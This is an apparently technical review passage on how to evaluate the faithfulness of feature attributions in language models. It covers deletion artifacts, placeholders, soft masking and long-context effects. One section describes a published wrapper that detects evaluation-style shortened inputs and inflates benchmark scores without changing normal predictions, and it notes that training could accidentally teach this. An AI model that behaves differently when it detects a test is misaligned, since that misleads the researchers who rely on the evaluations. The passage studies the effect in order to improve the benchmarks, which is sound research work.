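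ROAR (remove and retrain) was proposed as a general test, but it takes a lot of computation. The original study made 540 altered data sets and trained five classifiers on each, and retraining a large language model for every ranking would be impractical. ROAR also tests new models instead of the one that needs explaining, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

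In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say the objection needs a different argument. For one trained model, they write, there is no doubt about what changed the prediction, because the experimenter replaced part of the input and nothing else. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in its training, the output depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. Two models that behave alike on normal text could then get different explanations.

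To remedy this, they added a copy of each training example with 50–95% of the words removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets and raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points.

The training also changed the explanation scores. On SNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, the ordinary classifier was 1.5 points more confident with only the words found by a random search than with the full text. For classifiers trained on shortened texts, confidence fell by 15.4 points with the best words the search found. Searching through many subsets can therefore find words that pass the keep test only because the classifier behaves oddly on fragments. On the other data sets in the main comparison, the keep scores changed much less, but the removal scores from random search fell on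 all of them, by up to 24 points.

#### Raising the scores without changing normal predictions

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how far these scores can depend on behaviour that never appears in normal use. They put a wrapper around a text classifier. A detector identifies whether the input is a complete text, the top-ranked words alone, or a text without those words. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier, so its normal predictions and explanations stay the same. It assigns the predicted label a probability of 1 when the input is the top-ranked words alone, and 0 when those words are missing.

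On film reviews, the wrapper raised the ERASER removal score (comprehensiveness) by an average of 0.59 and the keep score (sufficiency, sign reversed so that higher is better) by 0.05. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the scores rose by 0.63 and 0.20. These are large increases, since the two scores can't add up to more than 1. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words had a removal score of 0.65 on film reviews, compared with 0.38 for the best real method without it. But the published figures for random words are identical on both data sets, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

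The keep score on film reviews could rise only slightly, because the top-ranked words alone already gave the original classifier an average confidence of 85.8%. Nobody would use such a wrapper in practice, but training a model to do well on keep and removal tests could accidentally have a similar effect. The model might learn to recognise shortened inputs without changing how it answers from complete ones.

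### What happens with language models

Fluent text matters more for a general-purpose language model than for a classifier trained on one task. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) altered 10–50% of the words in sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as abnormal if Gemma-2b, a small model, gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The table shows ranges across three attribution methods for choosing which words to alter.

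| Change to the chosen words | Abnormal for the model trained on this task (%) | Abnormal for the general instruction-following model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Replaced with a placeholder token | 0–1.8 | 93.3–99.8 |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Rewritten by another model | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

The general model is closer to what people use today. For that model, how good each attribution method looked also depended on the kind of replacement, but the results agreed well when different models did the rewriting.

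An abnormal prompt doesn't always lead to a different answer. Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) shortened worked examples and could remove an average of 79–86% of the characters for two models with 70 billion parameters or more, compared with 52% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The lowest figure, 44%, was for a 24-billion-parameter model, so size wasn't the only factor. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) used attribution scores to shorten prompts by 20%, and most models did as well as before on four tasks. These results make it less likely that every gap confuses a recent model, but they can't rule out shortcuts, because a model using a shortcut can also give the same answer.

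A model can also perform better simply because its prompt is shorter. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. At that length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. In another test, with blank space instead of essays, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, while a Gemini model gained 6.2. A model may therefore do better on the kept pieces of a long context than on the full context, even when the deleted text wasn't misleading.

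Liu disagrees about the effect of length on retrieval, where the model only has to find and repeat a fact. In Liu's test the fact was a code, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still found it in 96–99% of cases with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text. Liu thinks length may still affect reasoning, so the two studies can both be right.

### What can replace the deleted text?

Placeholders preserve the original length and layout, but a run of special tokens can be stranger input than a gap, as the table above shows. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied how placeholders can push a model towards a particular answer. For instance, blanking half the words in an exam question might make a model choose option A far more often than usual. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string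 "UNKWORDS", and ran similar tests on images and tables of patient data.

A small linear formula can reduce the bias without retraining the model. It adjusts the model's scores for the answer options so that its choices on altered inputs match its choices on the originals as closely as possible. Across the kinds of data tested, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. But it requires access to the scores and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't suit free-form text. It also treats the original choice as correct even when placeholders have replaced the evidence for it, so it could make an insufficient set look better than it is.

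Replacing the missing pieces with neutral text of equal length keeps the prompt from getting shorter. Liu's results for the same Qwen model on general-knowledge questions show that this text has to be readable.

| Added text, up to 4,096 tokens in total | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Readable neutral text | 57.5 |
| The same text, hidden from attention | 53.9 |
| Blank space | 36.0 |

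Hiding text from attention creates a long jump in position between the visible parts, and Liu thinks the model's training included no such jumps. In the earlier comparison of deleting whole documents with replacing them, using neutral text changed the averages little. Running both versions of a keep test shows whether length matters for a particular answer, but it takes extra computation. Neutral text still doesn't prevent the shortcut in the Orlo example, because sentences about the weather don't restore a competing month.

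Passages from other prompts can do that if the experimenter chooses them well. Replacing E with "Norvik's Lisbon office opened in May" would add another month that the model could answer with, while a random passage about football wouldn't. Someone has to check that the replacement doesn't contain the answer or contradict the kept facts. Averaging over several replacements is also better, since any one passage could have its own effect. Even natural-sounding text can affect the answer. When Hase and colleagues averaged predictions over plausible substitute words, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method of removal, perhaps because the substitutes suggested a different label.

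Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use soft masking, which sets random elements of each token's vector to zero instead of removing the whole token. A token with an attribution score of 0.8 keeps each element with probability 0.8 in the keep test and 0.2 in the removal test. Zhao and Aletras checked how often each test rated a real attribution method above random scores. Soft masking raised this rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for the removal test and from 0.349 to 0.462, still less than half, for the keep test.

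Soft masking can also change the conclusion of a study. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) reports that ordinary removal scores on French tasks were 1.51 times the random baseline for a French model and 1.06 times for a multilingual one. With soft masking, both were about 1.10. Either unusual inputs caused the original difference, or soft masking removes too little to reveal it. The method requires access to the model's vectors, and both studies used small classifiers. It also tests a whole set of scores, so it can't show whether A1 and C1 alone are enough.

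The experimenter can keep the chosen pieces in every prompt and try several patterns of deleting the rest, which takes more runs but needs no access to the model's internals. With C1 as the chosen piece, there are 16 combinations of the other four pieces, and the probability of "March" falls below 0.8 only in the two that contain E and no ownership sentence. An average over all 16 would hide this, so the lowest result is more informative. {A1, C1} passes with every combination of the other three pieces. When there are many pieces, the experimenter can add back each deleted piece alone, which takes one run per piece. A drop in probability doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the added piece might contradict the evidence.

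Training on shortened contexts makes them familiar to the model, but it also changes the model under study, and outside researchers usually can't retrain a commercial model. The training target also matters. Hase and colleagues kept the original label even when deletion had removed the evidence for it, which could teach a model to guess. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, which should reduce false sufficiency but could make a model reject a short context that does contain the answer. A better target for a keep test would be the original answer when the remaining text supports it and "unanswerable" when it doesn't, but someone would have to label each shortened context.

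Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, make small changes to the input instead of deleting parts of it, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym. Once the model's output changes, they check whether the attribution scores change too. This can expose a poor attribution method, but it doesn't test whether any set of pieces is enough to produce the answer.

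### Scoring the old answer or generating a new one

An unusual prompt affects the two ways of measuring the answer differently. Suppose the stored answer is "It opened in March" and the keep run contains only C1. A cautious model might begin with "The text doesn't say who owns Orlo". Fixed-response scoring would then give the opening word "It" a low probability, perhaps 0.04 instead of 0.8. But the probability of "March" after "It opened in" could still be 0.85, because the preceding stored words already lead the model to name a month.

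The probability of the whole answer therefore falls about twentyfold, although the model still favours the same month once it has to name one. Looking at each token's probability separately reveals this. If the experimenter scores only the word "March", the answer seems unchanged, and only generating a new answer reveals that the model would no longer have given it.

A new answer also shows how the model failed. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model had to calculate x3 from the statements that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it repeated all three statements correctly but concluded that it couldn't determine x3. This answer shows that the model had the evidence and failed to use it, whereas a low probability for "146" could also mean that it had forgotten the numbers or added them wrongly. When a keep test fails, running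 both measurements on the same shortened prompts is worth the extra compute.

### Deleting whole facts instead of words

Parts of the objection are weaker for keep tests on whole facts. Deleting words from a sentence breaks its grammar, whereas deleting a whole sentence or document usually leaves ordinary text. Language models also routinely receive prompts of very different lengths. A retrieval system, for example, may supply two passages for one question and twenty for the next. The high rates of abnormal text that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured therefore probably don't carry over to whole passages. A detector like the one in Hsia and colleagues' wrapper should also be less able to distinguish a shortened prompt from a naturally short one.

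Deleting a whole sentence can still leave a pronoun in another sentence unclear. If C1 said "It opened its Lisbon office in March" and the sentence before it named Venn, deleting the earlier sentence would leave "It" with nothing to refer to. The experimenter can replace such pronouns with names before dividing the text, but the full run must then use the edited text too for the comparison to be fair.

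The shortcut created by deleting distractors is at least as serious a problem when whole facts are deleted as when words are. A prompt that contains only C1 is normal, fluent text, so a check for abnormal text would not flag it. The experimenter can detect the false result only by putting E, or another sentence with a rival month, back into the prompt.
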